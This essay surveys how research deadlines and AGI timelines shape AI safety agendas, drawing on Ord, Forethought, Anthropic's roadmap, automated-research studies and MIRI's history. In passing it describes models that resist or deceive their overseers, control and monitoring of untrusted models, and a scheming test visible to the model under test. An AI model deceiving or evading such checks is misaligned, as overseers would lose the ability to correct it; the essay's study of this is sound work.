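# Deadlines in AI Safety Research and What Outlasts Them

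## What a research deadline is and what can outlast it

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' wishes. The field's early arguments came from writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines that people could no longer oversee. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning those worries into technical work on five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing systems from exploiting loopholes in how people score them ("reward hacking"), supervising more work than people can check, letting systems learn by trial and error without dangerous trials, and making them behave well in conditions unlike those of training. More recent work also deals with systems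 that may resist the people checking them. The priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include tests that a model cannot tell apart from real use and methods of control that still hold when a model works against them.

The date matters because most of this work is preparation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and many researchers expect the worst dangers to come from systems at or above that level. Definitions vary, but in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think powerful AI could plausibly exist by 2030. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which the potential harms are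 so large that researchers have to prepare remedies before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. A remedy that arrives after the system it was meant to make safe may be useless. So researchers who expect AGI in three years have reason to choose different problems from those who expect it in thirty, and their funders have reason to pay for different things.

A research deadline is a date after which a result loses much of its value, or a date by which someone has committed to produce it. People often confuse the two.

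### The vocabulary

A *research agenda* is a stated set of questions, with a method and a reason for answering them. *Interpretability*, the attempt to understand what happens inside an AI model, is one of the larger agendas in the field.

A *timeline* is a person's probability distribution over when a given AI capability will arrive. In conversation, people usually reduce it to a single year. That year is a *forecast date*, the date by which someone expects the capability or the danger, most often the median of the distribution. Ord (2026), a philosopher, shows in *Broad Timelines* how much information this loses. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

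A *target date* is the date by which a programme commits to delivering a result. *Lead time* is the time from starting a piece of research to having something usable. Ord estimates the lead time of a book at about five years, including planning, the contract, writing, the publisher's delays and the year or more before readers act on it. He sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives in that time, so a book started now keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no AI deadline. This discount is smaller than many people would guess, even though the calculation makes the harsh assumption that a book is worthless if it comes too late.

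*Leverage* is the good a given effort would do if AGI arrived at a given time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates it from the probability that AGI arrives then. If p(t) is the chance that AGI arrives in year t, and L(t) is a project's leverage in that case, the project's expected value is the sum of p(t) × L(t) over all years. Two people who share a timeline can therefore disagree about what to work on because they disagree about L(t).

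Urgency and importance need separating too. Write V(d) for the good a result does if it arrives on date d. Work is important if V is substantial on at least some dates, and urgent if V falls steeply as d gets later. Suppose a company will withdraw a chatbot in six weeks, and an engineer is rushing to stop it from writing rude limericks. The fix is urgent, since in six weeks it will be worth nothing, but it was never worth much. (Work with no value whatever cannot be urgent in this sense, because it has nothing to lose.)

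A problem can be important without being urgent. Shah and colleagues, for example, leave new risks from superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to future work, although they regard such systems as a serious possibility. They assume that AI capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps, so researchers can plan for the next few steps and defer the rest. If this assumption is wrong, the deferred work is already urgent.

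### How a forecast date becomes a target date

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay Amodei published in April 2025, contains all three quantities. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, forecast that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He estimated the lead time by saying he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, or somewhere between 2030 and 2035, interpretability could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. Anthropic's target was to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

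The target therefore falls at least three years before the end of the lead time. The two endpoints are worded differently, and the 2027 goal may be the more modest one, but the date most likely comes from the forecast. A team that expects the dangerous system by year X promises a safeguard by X because anything later would be too late. Setting the deadline this way doesn't make the research go faster. Amodei saw this problem and also proposed a way to gain time. He argued that controls on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability catch up.

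Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* makes the same connection for a whole company. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it expects to have met most of its safety goals "by that point". Two of the goals in place in October 2026 are due by January 1, 2027. One is a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, and the other is a central record of the company's critical AI development that AI can search for signs of trouble. The target date for a broad hardening of security is July 2027, which is later than the earliest date in that forecast.

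The company says it also publishes dates because they act as a "forcing function" on departments that would otherwise struggle to coordinate. A target can help them coordinate even if the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong.

Researchers can forecast a near date without setting a target date for their work. Shah and colleagues respond to their own forecast of 2030 with an "anytime" approach, a safety plan that developers can put into use quickly whenever they need it and improve if they have longer. This narrows their choice of research. They concentrate on measures that fit easily into current ways of training models, and they note that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time.

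### Why the two fail differently

Businesses often confuse forecasts with goals. OTexts' textbook chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals* says that forecasts should predict the future as accurately as possible, while goals are what people would like to happen, and that managers often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. Anthropic does supply such forecasts. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of targets the company has met, changed or dropped, gives entries labels such as "moderate confidence". These labels are forecasts about the targets, separate from the forecast about AI.

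The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the underlying difference with an example quoted in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the shopping list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its account of Anscombe that the detective can fix his mistake by changing what he wrote. Crossing a missed item off the shopping list doesn't fix the shopper's mistake, because he still doesn't have the item.

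A forecast date is like the detective's record. If the year passes without AGI, the forecaster may have been wrong (or only unlucky, since a median leaves half the probability for later), and the remedy is a better forecast. A target date is like the shopping list. If the year passes without the promised detector, the team has not delivered, and changing the date does not produce the detector. Either failure can happen without the other. A team can finish on time for an AI system that is still ten years away, or be only half done when the AI arrives on schedule.

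Sobel and Copp quote the example to attack a theory built on it, that beliefs and desires differ in which way they must fit the world. They point out that some beliefs survive every contrary appearance and some desires do not last. Their fair-weather fan, for instance, stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing. The distinction between forecasts and targets does not depend on the theory, because people usually state which of the two they are offering. But the counterexamples show why the way someone later treats a date is poor evidence of whether it was a forecast or a target. A forecaster may cling to a date after the evidence has turned against it, and a team may lose interest in a target it is about to miss.

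Anthropic's archive has examples of most of the possible outcomes for a target. The company aimed to build an automated method that could find ways around its safeguards as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them, and finished almost three months early. It moved the first phase of a project on extreme security from May to September 2026 because it preferred to put the staff on other security work. It then judged the goal "broadly achieved", although it had put little effort into the physical controls. A goal on checking that its models follow their published principles had a target of October 1, 2026. Anthropic retired it on October 19, having completed some parts but stress-tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended.

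None of these outcomes is evidence about whether AI will be automating research teams in early 2027. The forecast, however, counted against one project before that project had reported. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated computer networks were feasible within the one to two years in which powerful AI might appear.

### The five parts of durability

*Durability* here means the survival of any part of a research agenda after the agenda's first deadline. The parts are the question, the methods, the results, the organisation and the people, and each can survive without the others. The list excludes money because money is only a means of sustaining these parts.

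The division doesn't fit every case neatly. Suppose a company sets up a team of ten to find out whether a language model is hiding something it knows, and promises a working detector by the end of 2027. The team trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity, which works on small models but fails on large ones. Early in 2028 the company closes the team. A medical software firm starts using the classifier to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. Three of the ten researchers continue the work at a university, and the other seven leave the field. Nobody can yet tell whether a large model is hiding something.

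The organisation no longer exists. The method has lasted, but it is now used to study a different question, so a count of safety papers would miss it. Three of the ten people remain, and the original question has lasted because someone is still working on it. If all ten had left, the question would still be open but quite possibly forgotten.

The team's most valuable finding, that the classifier fails on large models, lasts only if someone published it. If it sits in the company's files, the next group may well spend a year rediscovering it. The same part-by-part assessment applies to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded in 2024.

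An organisation can also last through *goal succession*, which means adopting a new purpose after the old one is achieved, abandoned or out of date. The name, the building and perhaps the staff carry on, but the original question may not, so the organisation's survival is weak evidence that the agenda has survived.

Amodei's history of interpretability shows that some parts of a research effort can outlast others. Chris Olah studied what goes on inside neural networks at Google, then at OpenAI, then at Anthropic, so the question and at least one of the people working on it outlasted two institutional homes. The methods changed more. Early work looked for single neurons with a clear meaning, such as one that responded to cars. But most neurons in language models mixed many concepts, and progress stalled until researchers borrowed sparse autoencoders, an existing technique from signal processing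 that picks out meaningful combinations of neurons. Anthropic used the technique to find over 30 million such combinations in one medium-sized model. No deadline passed during this history, so it doesn't show how a missed deadline affects each part. Amodei also took part in the events he describes, and he warns that what he saw at the three companies colours his account.

### Where the evidence comes from

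Evidence about AI safety itself is recent, and much of it comes from the organisations doing the work. Their statements are good evidence of what someone promised, by when, and how the wording later changed. Anthropic keeps the old versions of its goals, which makes changes easier to trace. The statements are weaker evidence of whether the work succeeded, since each company judges its own results, and of why plans changed. Anthropic has also redacted parts of its public roadmap.

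Outside observers have done less. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, along with a risk that members of the community come to think alike. These findings help explain how one expected date might spread through a field, but the study does not follow any piece of research past its date.

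Formal models can show what follows from stated assumptions about timelines and leverage, and which assumption a conclusion depends on, but they cannot supply the assumptions. Forethought calls its paper a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

Evidence of what happens over decades has to come from histories and sociological studies of other fields, where the deadline passed long ago and a historian can trace all five parts. Their lessons are hard to apply to AI safety. When a programme promised a machine or a cure by a given year, people could usually tell whether it had produced one. With AGI, Ord expects that people may have trouble naming the year it arrived, even afterwards. The danger is also uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is still too little evidence to determine reliably whether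 the capabilities and tendencies of today's systems would grow into a loss of human control. Other fields can show that a method may outlive its programme by decades, but they don't provide a rate at which AI safety methods will do so.

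## The argument from a near date to a choice of research

A researcher who thinks dangerous AI may be only a few years away can reason from that belief to a choice of project as follows. Research that people haven't finished before dangerous AI arrives won't help. Effort does more good in the scenarios where it arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the danger will be greater. So it is better to choose research that can be finished soon, such as monitoring today's models for misbehaviour, than research that could take decades, such as a mathematical theory of what an agent is.

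Each step is plausible in a weak form, but the conclusion depends on stronger versions of some steps. Most of the disagreement is about whether those stronger versions are true.

### How likely an early date has to be

One objection is that AGI may well not arrive soon. In Robert Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord gives several reasons to expect a longer wait. AI systems keep mastering tests, but nobody knows how many more remain before AGI. Companies increased the computing power behind their models partly by spending more and by redirecting existing chip capacity to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely. The biggest recent gains came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer and the model can try again, but most other work can't be checked this way.

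The reply is that the argument only needs a large enough chance of early arrival. Ord agrees that the chance is worth acting on. He can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he thinks governments make a bigger mistake by neglecting early arrival than his colleagues do by being overconfident about it. But anyone who makes this argument then has to say how large the chance must be.

The expected-value formula, which adds up probability times leverage over the possible arrival dates, gives a way to do this. With three dates it is:

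value of an agenda = p(2027) × L(2027) + p(2035) × L(2035) + p(2045) × L(2045)

In an example with invented numbers, AI could arrive in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Agenda A produces something usable before 2027 but is worth less if AI arrives later, because other people would have done similar work by then anyway. Agenda B has nothing to offer in 2027 but a great deal by 2045.

| | Leverage, 2027 | Leverage, 2035 | Leverage, 2045 | Value at odds of 30/40/30 | Value at odds of 50/30/20 |
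|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick agenda A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.70 |
| Slow agenda B | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

With probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, A scores 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.075 = 0.575 and B scores 0 + 0.32 + 0.3 = 0.62, so B, the slow agenda, is slightly better. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, A is much better, scoring 0.70 to B's 0.44.

The ranking changes at a lower probability of 2027 than those two cases suggest. If the two later dates keep their relative odds of four to three, A overtakes B once the probability of 2027 passes about 33%. It would be hard to defend a forecast of 30% against one of 34%, but a mistake at that point loses little value because the agendas are then worth nearly the same. Picking B when the probability of early arrival is really 50% loses much more.

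Leverage matters as much as probability. At the original odds of 30/40/30, raising A's leverage in 2027 from 1 to 1.2 puts it ahead. Someone who thinks quick work does a fifth more good in the early scenario would therefore choose A on the same forecast.

B's leverage of zero in 2027 rests on the claim that unfinished research is worthless. At odds of 50/30/20, B would need a leverage of 0.52 in 2027 to match A overall, which means the unfinished slow work would have to be worth about half as much as the finished quick work.

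### Whether effort counts for more if AI comes early

The case for higher leverage in the early scenario is that if AI arrives in 2027, the people already working on safety will be a large share of everyone who ever does, and the risk they are trying to reduce will be larger. Forethought, a research organisation, accepts both points in its January 2026 note but thinks they leave out too much.

The note compares three scenarios, defined by when AI can do all AI research and development without people. In the first, this happens by the end of 2027. One of today's leading American companies probably reaches this point first, and better software then drives very rapid progress. The world still looks much as it does now, with no binding international agreements on the technology and no major US government investment in safety research. The AI safety community is fairly rich from its investments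 in AI companies, but it probably can't spend most of the money effectively in time.

If full automation comes by the end of 2035, the United States will probably still lead, though perhaps through different companies or a government project, and China will have a substantial chance of leading instead. Governments and businesses will have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better. If full automation comes by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation will probably be slower than in the earlier scenarios, so people might have a long time to use human-level AI to work on safety.

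Forethought then separates two ways of doing good. Someone can reduce the risk that AI takes over, or can improve what happens if it doesn't, for instance by preventing a coup that uses AI. The value of each is a product:

- *takeover impact* = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if AI does not take over
- *trajectory impact* = improvement in that future × probability that AI does not take over

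People who argue for early leverage usually consider only the reduction in risk. But preventing an AI takeover achieves less if twenty people then seize control of everything.

To estimate how good the future would be in each scenario, the note multiplies four probabilities: that no group of fewer than twenty people ends up controlling nearly all resources, that no other catastrophe ruins things, that enough people with good enough values hold power, and that those people then avoid serious mistakes in working out what they want and in bargaining with each other. Two estimators, called Mia and Will in the note, estimated these separately. Mia's figures multiply to 0.21 for the short scenario (2027) and 0.27 for the medium one (2035), and Will's to 0.044 and 0.068. The future is therefore worth 29% more in the medium scenario on Mia's numbers and 54% more on Will's, which the note rounds to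 30–50%.

Mia's estimates are four or five times Will's, mainly because she gives a 57–65% chance to good enough values and he gives 16–20%. This difference doesn't much affect the comparison between dates, because pessimism that applies equally to every scenario cancels out of the ratios. But the agreement between their ratios isn't strong confirmation, because both assume that extreme concentration of power is about 50% likely if China gains a decisive advantage, and Will credits Mia with one of his arguments.

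The note also puts the medium future at 55–90% better than the long one, largely because authoritarian governments would have more influence by 2045. The 90% figure seems to come from an arithmetic error. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. Using 0.16 would make the medium future about 75% better.

Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet this threshold, because skilled people would be the scarce resource. It doubts that funders would, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years. A longer wait gives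 funders time to build organisations, and perhaps a period in which they can pay for thousands of AI researchers. Forethought therefore advises funders to aim at dates nearer 2035, though how fast they should spend before then is a separate question with its own models. It tentatively advises people trying to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover to aim at 2045, when it thinks a takeover is less likely to spoil their work.

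The growth of the field also affects these comparisons. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the field's people and much of its money, at 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply the community's resources by about two to six. But governments and other donors would also have had longer to respond, so the best opportunities might be gone.

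The authors acknowledge that their numbers can't support firm conclusions. At first they expected the longest timelines to have the best futures, but the exercise changed their minds. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rank the short timelines first. Several of the inputs are, in their words, "illegible guesses", and they most want readers to keep the multiplication.

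A defender of quick work can accept the multiplication and still have a good case. A handicap of 30–50% is small compared with the differences in what one person can get done, and someone whose methods a leading AI company would adopt next month may well have several times more influence in 2027 than in 2035. But this argument is specific to that person, and it gives a student or a foundation much less reason to do the same.

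### Switching later

Another argument favours quick work even for people who think early and late arrival equally likely. If they prepare for an early date and AI hasn't arrived by then, they still have years for slower projects, whereas if they prepare for a late date and AI comes early, they get no second attempt. Forethought adds that research aimed at the early scenarios builds a community of researchers who could later move to other problems.

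However, the argument fails for work that must be done in sequence over many years. Suppose AI will arrive either five or fifteen years from now, and a team spends the first five years on quick projects. If AI has not arrived by then, ten years remain, which is enough time for a project that takes eight years but not for one that takes twelve. The team needed to begin the twelve-year project by the end of year three. The latest safe start is the arrival date minus the lead time, and for the longest projects that can come well before anyone knows whether the early date was right.

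Extra money often can't shorten such a sequence. Forethought's examples are mostly about people and institutions: reaching students before they choose careers, supporting politicians who begin in state office, and building up AI safety research in China. A donor who discovers that there is more time than expected can't use money to turn a state legislator into a senator any faster.

It is less clear whether technical research has the same structure. In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord calls the problem "serial depth" and compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before starting the next. A long chain of new ideas might work the same way, each depending on the last. But Ord says he is least certain of this factor, and that the examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most. The exception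 is therefore well supported for training people and building institutions, but mostly a guess for theory.

The simple argument also leaves out the difficulty of switching. A team recruited to build monitoring software may not have the mathematicians it would need for the slow project, and the option to switch is worth less if nobody on the staff could do the new work.

### The same considerations with a distant date

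Ord's essay recommended almost the opposite order, with general preparation first and specific research later. His main reason, which he called nearsightedness, was that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that the danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that better tools would have made it easy later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

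He thought other kinds of work benefited from an early start. *Course setting* means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction, which is more useful before the field has gone far. *Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. *Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. He estimated that an hour spent recruiting people to the cause could produce a hundred hours of future work. He allowed for some early research on specific risks, but chiefly for its side effects, since it could show whether a risk was real, win academic respect, or keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive.

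These conclusions depended on the date. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers in the group. That gave him 25 to 35 years. His present median for transformative AI is 2038, about twelve years away. Nearsightedness ought to be a smaller problem now, because researchers can experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. His essay's reasoning implies that more of the effort should have moved to specific research.

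Even so, Ord still defends slow projects. In the interview with Wiblin, he concedes that the risk of being overtaken by AI could cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even half. He thinks the project is still easily worth choosing if it would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternative. Most of his examples are new organisations, academic fields, movements and government careers, which in 2014 he would have called growth, but he also includes alternatives to current methods of aligning AI.

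Ord's other objection is to the last step of the near-date argument, from "quick work is valuable" to "choose quick work". The formula treats an agenda's leverage as fixed, but leverage falls as more people join. If a thousand researchers conclude that agenda A is better than agenda B, the thousandth to join A probably adds less than the first to join B. Ord recommends that the field cover every plausible date while individuals specialise. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build something over ten years shouldn't drop it because AI might come first. He suspects that some do so to avoid feeling like a "chump" if their project suddenly becomes obsolete, but that feeling, though understandable, wouldn't be evidence that they had chosen badly.

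### Leaving slow research for AI to finish

The claim that unfinished research won't help meets a more direct challenge in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a forum post that other writers were already citing in April 2025. If AI systems become able to do research, people can ask them to continue agendas that human researchers had no hope of finishing in time. How well they can do so depends on how well people already understand the agenda. The existing work therefore acts as a direction to the machines, and even a few months of progress might improve it. The post has theoretical subjects in mind, such as decision theory and "agent foundations", the study of what goals and agency are. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long associated with this kind of theory, has since changed its strategy.)

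If this is right, B's leverage in 2027 isn't zero. At odds of 50/30/20, that leverage would have to reach 0.52 for B's score to match A's, which is high for half-finished notes. One sceptic in the comments under the post guesses that short timelines make slow research about ten times less useful. If unfinished work gave B a tenth of its full leverage in 2027, its score at those odds would rise only from 0.44 to 0.49, still far below A's 0.70.

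Two studies from the summer of 2026 give some idea of what automated researchers could do with the work they inherit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its rules. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, surveyed the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and received a score. Five agents worked on each fault, repeating this process for up to 48 hours and sharing their results on a forum.

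A method scored well only if it improved the model's results on all three to five tests for the fault, and the evaluators rejected it if it significantly damaged the model's general ability. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven faults the researchers attempted, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check.

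Another part of the study matters more for the question of unfinished research. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that began from one of the human ideas and 30 in which they chose their own direction. The researchers point out that this doesn't test whether human ideas help, because both groups of agents had read the same human literature. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the view that people should leave directions for AI. When the researchers removed the literature review from a run on flattery, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 29.4% when they had it. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference is only suggestive.

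The agents also tended to follow what was already prominent in that literature. On flattery, 98% of their methods built on one published approach, and on power-seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods. This supports the forum post's idea that existing research steers AI researchers, but agents with these habits might overlook a small theoretical agenda with a dozen papers.

All ten faults came with tests that could score an attempt in minutes, which slow agendas rarely have. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference. One paper was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike what it was made for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on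 AI models, and a separate computing budget. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, though they found a few minor results interesting. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. But both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. When the AI reviewers they consulted criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. Each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

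Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference is probably due more to the tasks than to the model. When a score arrives every half hour, an agent can make up for poor judgement with many attempts. On an open question, it has to decide for itself whether a failed experiment refutes the idea or was a bad experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went wrong in much the same ways, and the team plans further tests with newer models. The original researchers also withheld hints about promising approaches, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent can continue a human agenda from good notes. Still, the agents' early hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents abandoned them by the first evening. They might have done the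 same with hypotheses from better notes.

More capable models may overcome these weaknesses, but people would still have to tell whether the research was correct. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that people could fail to do so even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research involves judgements that have no clear standard of success and on which people are systematically unreliable. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. They may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as putting a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model under test can see.

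Later experiments have corrected many confident errors in physics, including the long-held belief that an invisible medium carried light. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on this kind of correction, since the experiment that exposes an error might be the release of a dangerous system. That risk changes which slow research is worth doing before AI can take it over. Work that would help people check an answer keeps its value better than work that only suggests where to look for one.

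Someone also has to want the research done. One commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that the leaders of AI companies will decide what their AI researchers work on, so an agenda they don't respect will probably be lost even if its notes are good. On this view, its supporters should spend their time making it credible. Another commenter replies that companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, so outsiders can pursue the work themselves. The response to this is that once AI can automate research, companies may keep most of their computing power for their own projects or stop offering their best models to the public.

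The agents that Chen and colleagues used for the ten faults cost about $4 an hour to run, which an outside group could easily afford, and they trained small models that anyone can download. But the team also had an agent improve the behaviour of an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, which required Anthropic's permission. The reply about public access therefore works better for theory and small experiments than for methods that researchers have to try on the most advanced systems.

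Other commenters object that preparing theory for a future AI takes time away from monitoring, interpretability or policy. One also suspects motivated reasoning, since the argument gives theorists a reason to continue what they were already doing. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, though theorists would have the same motive if it were true. On the present evidence, the prospect of AIs that can do research raises the value of unfinished slow work above zero, but probably not to half the value of something that already works.

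### A plan that works at any date

The "anytime" approach of Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoids relying entirely on one date. It can be added to the invented example as agenda C, with leverage of 0.5 in 2027, 0.6 in 2035 and 0.7 in 2045. C scores 0.60 at odds of 30/40/30 and 0.57 at 50/30/20, coming second both times. Someone who was sure of the odds would choose A or B, but C scores at most 0.13 less than the better of the two, while wrongly choosing B can lose 0.26. C therefore suits people who don't trust their own probabilities, which should be most people on this subject.

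The plan has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that behaves well. They then limit what the model can reach and monitor what it does, as a company might with an employee it can't fully trust, so that a failure of training need not become a disaster. Basic monitoring is possible now, and later research can improve it without replacing everything else.

The plan still uses forecasts, but they are narrower than a forecast of AGI. For misuse, Shah and colleagues propose to define the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, test whether models have reached it, and have safeguards ready by the time they expect a model to do so. A developer might forecast, for example, that a model will soon be able to help with a particular kind of cyberattack, and can check that forecast against each new model.

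The approach hedges much better against being wrong about when AGI arrives than about what kind of AI it will be. Its measures suit models built roughly as developers build them today. If AGI came in 2045 from a quite different technology, much of the work might have to start again, and people could need the slow theoretical research that the plan passes over.

It also relies to some extent on AI systems that do research. Shah and colleagues think automated research could speed up progress until people have very little time to notice and fix new problems, and that AI may then have to take on more of the safety work. Developers can have today's safeguards ready at short notice, but to improve them at that speed, they would have to trust research that people may be unable to check, if Bowkis and colleagues are right.

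## How AI safety programmes changed under a near date

A forecast can change an organisation's research, but so can failed projects, new models that make new experiments possible, and lost arguments about resources. Both kinds of reason played a part in four cases: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), OpenAI's Superalignment team, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and Anthropic's goal of diagnosing its models by 2027. Most of the evidence comes from people describing their own decisions afterwards.

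### MIRI

MIRI started with a target date. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to create a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was more intelligent. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He said this wasn't the most likely date, but he feared that people would use nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering) to fight wars that could kill everyone, and he thought 2010 was probably the deadline for getting a superhuman AI running first. His target for AI was therefore based on a forecast about nanotechnology. When he announced the plan on January 1, 2000, he said the date assumed that work would start soon.

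At first Yudkowsky planned for other people to do most of the work. Volunteers would help write the core of the program in the open, and companies would adopt early versions because they made software cheaper to develop. An institute would contribute one or two developers, and later a couple of dozen staff. He founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute. By April 2001 he had decided that a private team could build the seed AI in three stages, perhaps without any new industry, because he now understood the problem better and thought it might take fewer resources. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he gave the institute's long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI.

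In January 2001, a participant in the mailing-list discussion *What's in store for 2008?* asked Yudkowsky what he was relying on for a "2008 runaway". Yudkowsky (2001) answered that his thinking had shifted mainly because he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. Another participant asked where the funding and staffing plans were. Yudkowsky seems to have expected an earlier date because of what he believed about the method, rather than choosing the method because the date was close.

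The institute's next change had little to do with dates. According to MIRI's strategy update (2024), the founders had wanted to speed up superhuman AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky first looked into how to make such a system safe, he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. The institute made the safety problem its focus around 2003, about seven years before the 2010 target.

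From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly tried to build communities and fields of study concerned with human survival and better reasoning. It turned to agent foundations in 2013, and in 2017 to alignment projects that needed much more engineering. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the 2017 effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was judging the research, and did not say that a deadline had arrived.

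MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. It supported both research programmes on a smaller scale, debated with other researchers, and wrote up why it thought the danger was so great. In 2023 it made policy and communications its top priority. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, or at least to build the legal and technical means to halt it later.

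Three developments that year persuaded MIRI. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, the public and policymakers were more receptive to arguments about extinction than it had predicted, and prominent AI scientists and company leaders began to endorse those arguments. Only the first concerns how soon AGI might come. The other two made an alternative to research look more promising, and would have done so even if nobody had changed their forecast.

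MIRI expected AGI fairly soon. In autumn 2023 it asked most of its researchers how long they thought AGI would take, using the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most answers were under ten years, but one was 52. The median falls around 2032, so the date behind MIRI's current strategy has not yet passed.

MIRI included a dissent from Lisa Thiergart in a footnote to the same update. She agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but she thought research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium and long term and that MIRI should hire more staff for experiments. She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as ways to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. She also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from substantial new regulation in the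 next one to three years. Her argument did not depend on a later date for AGI.

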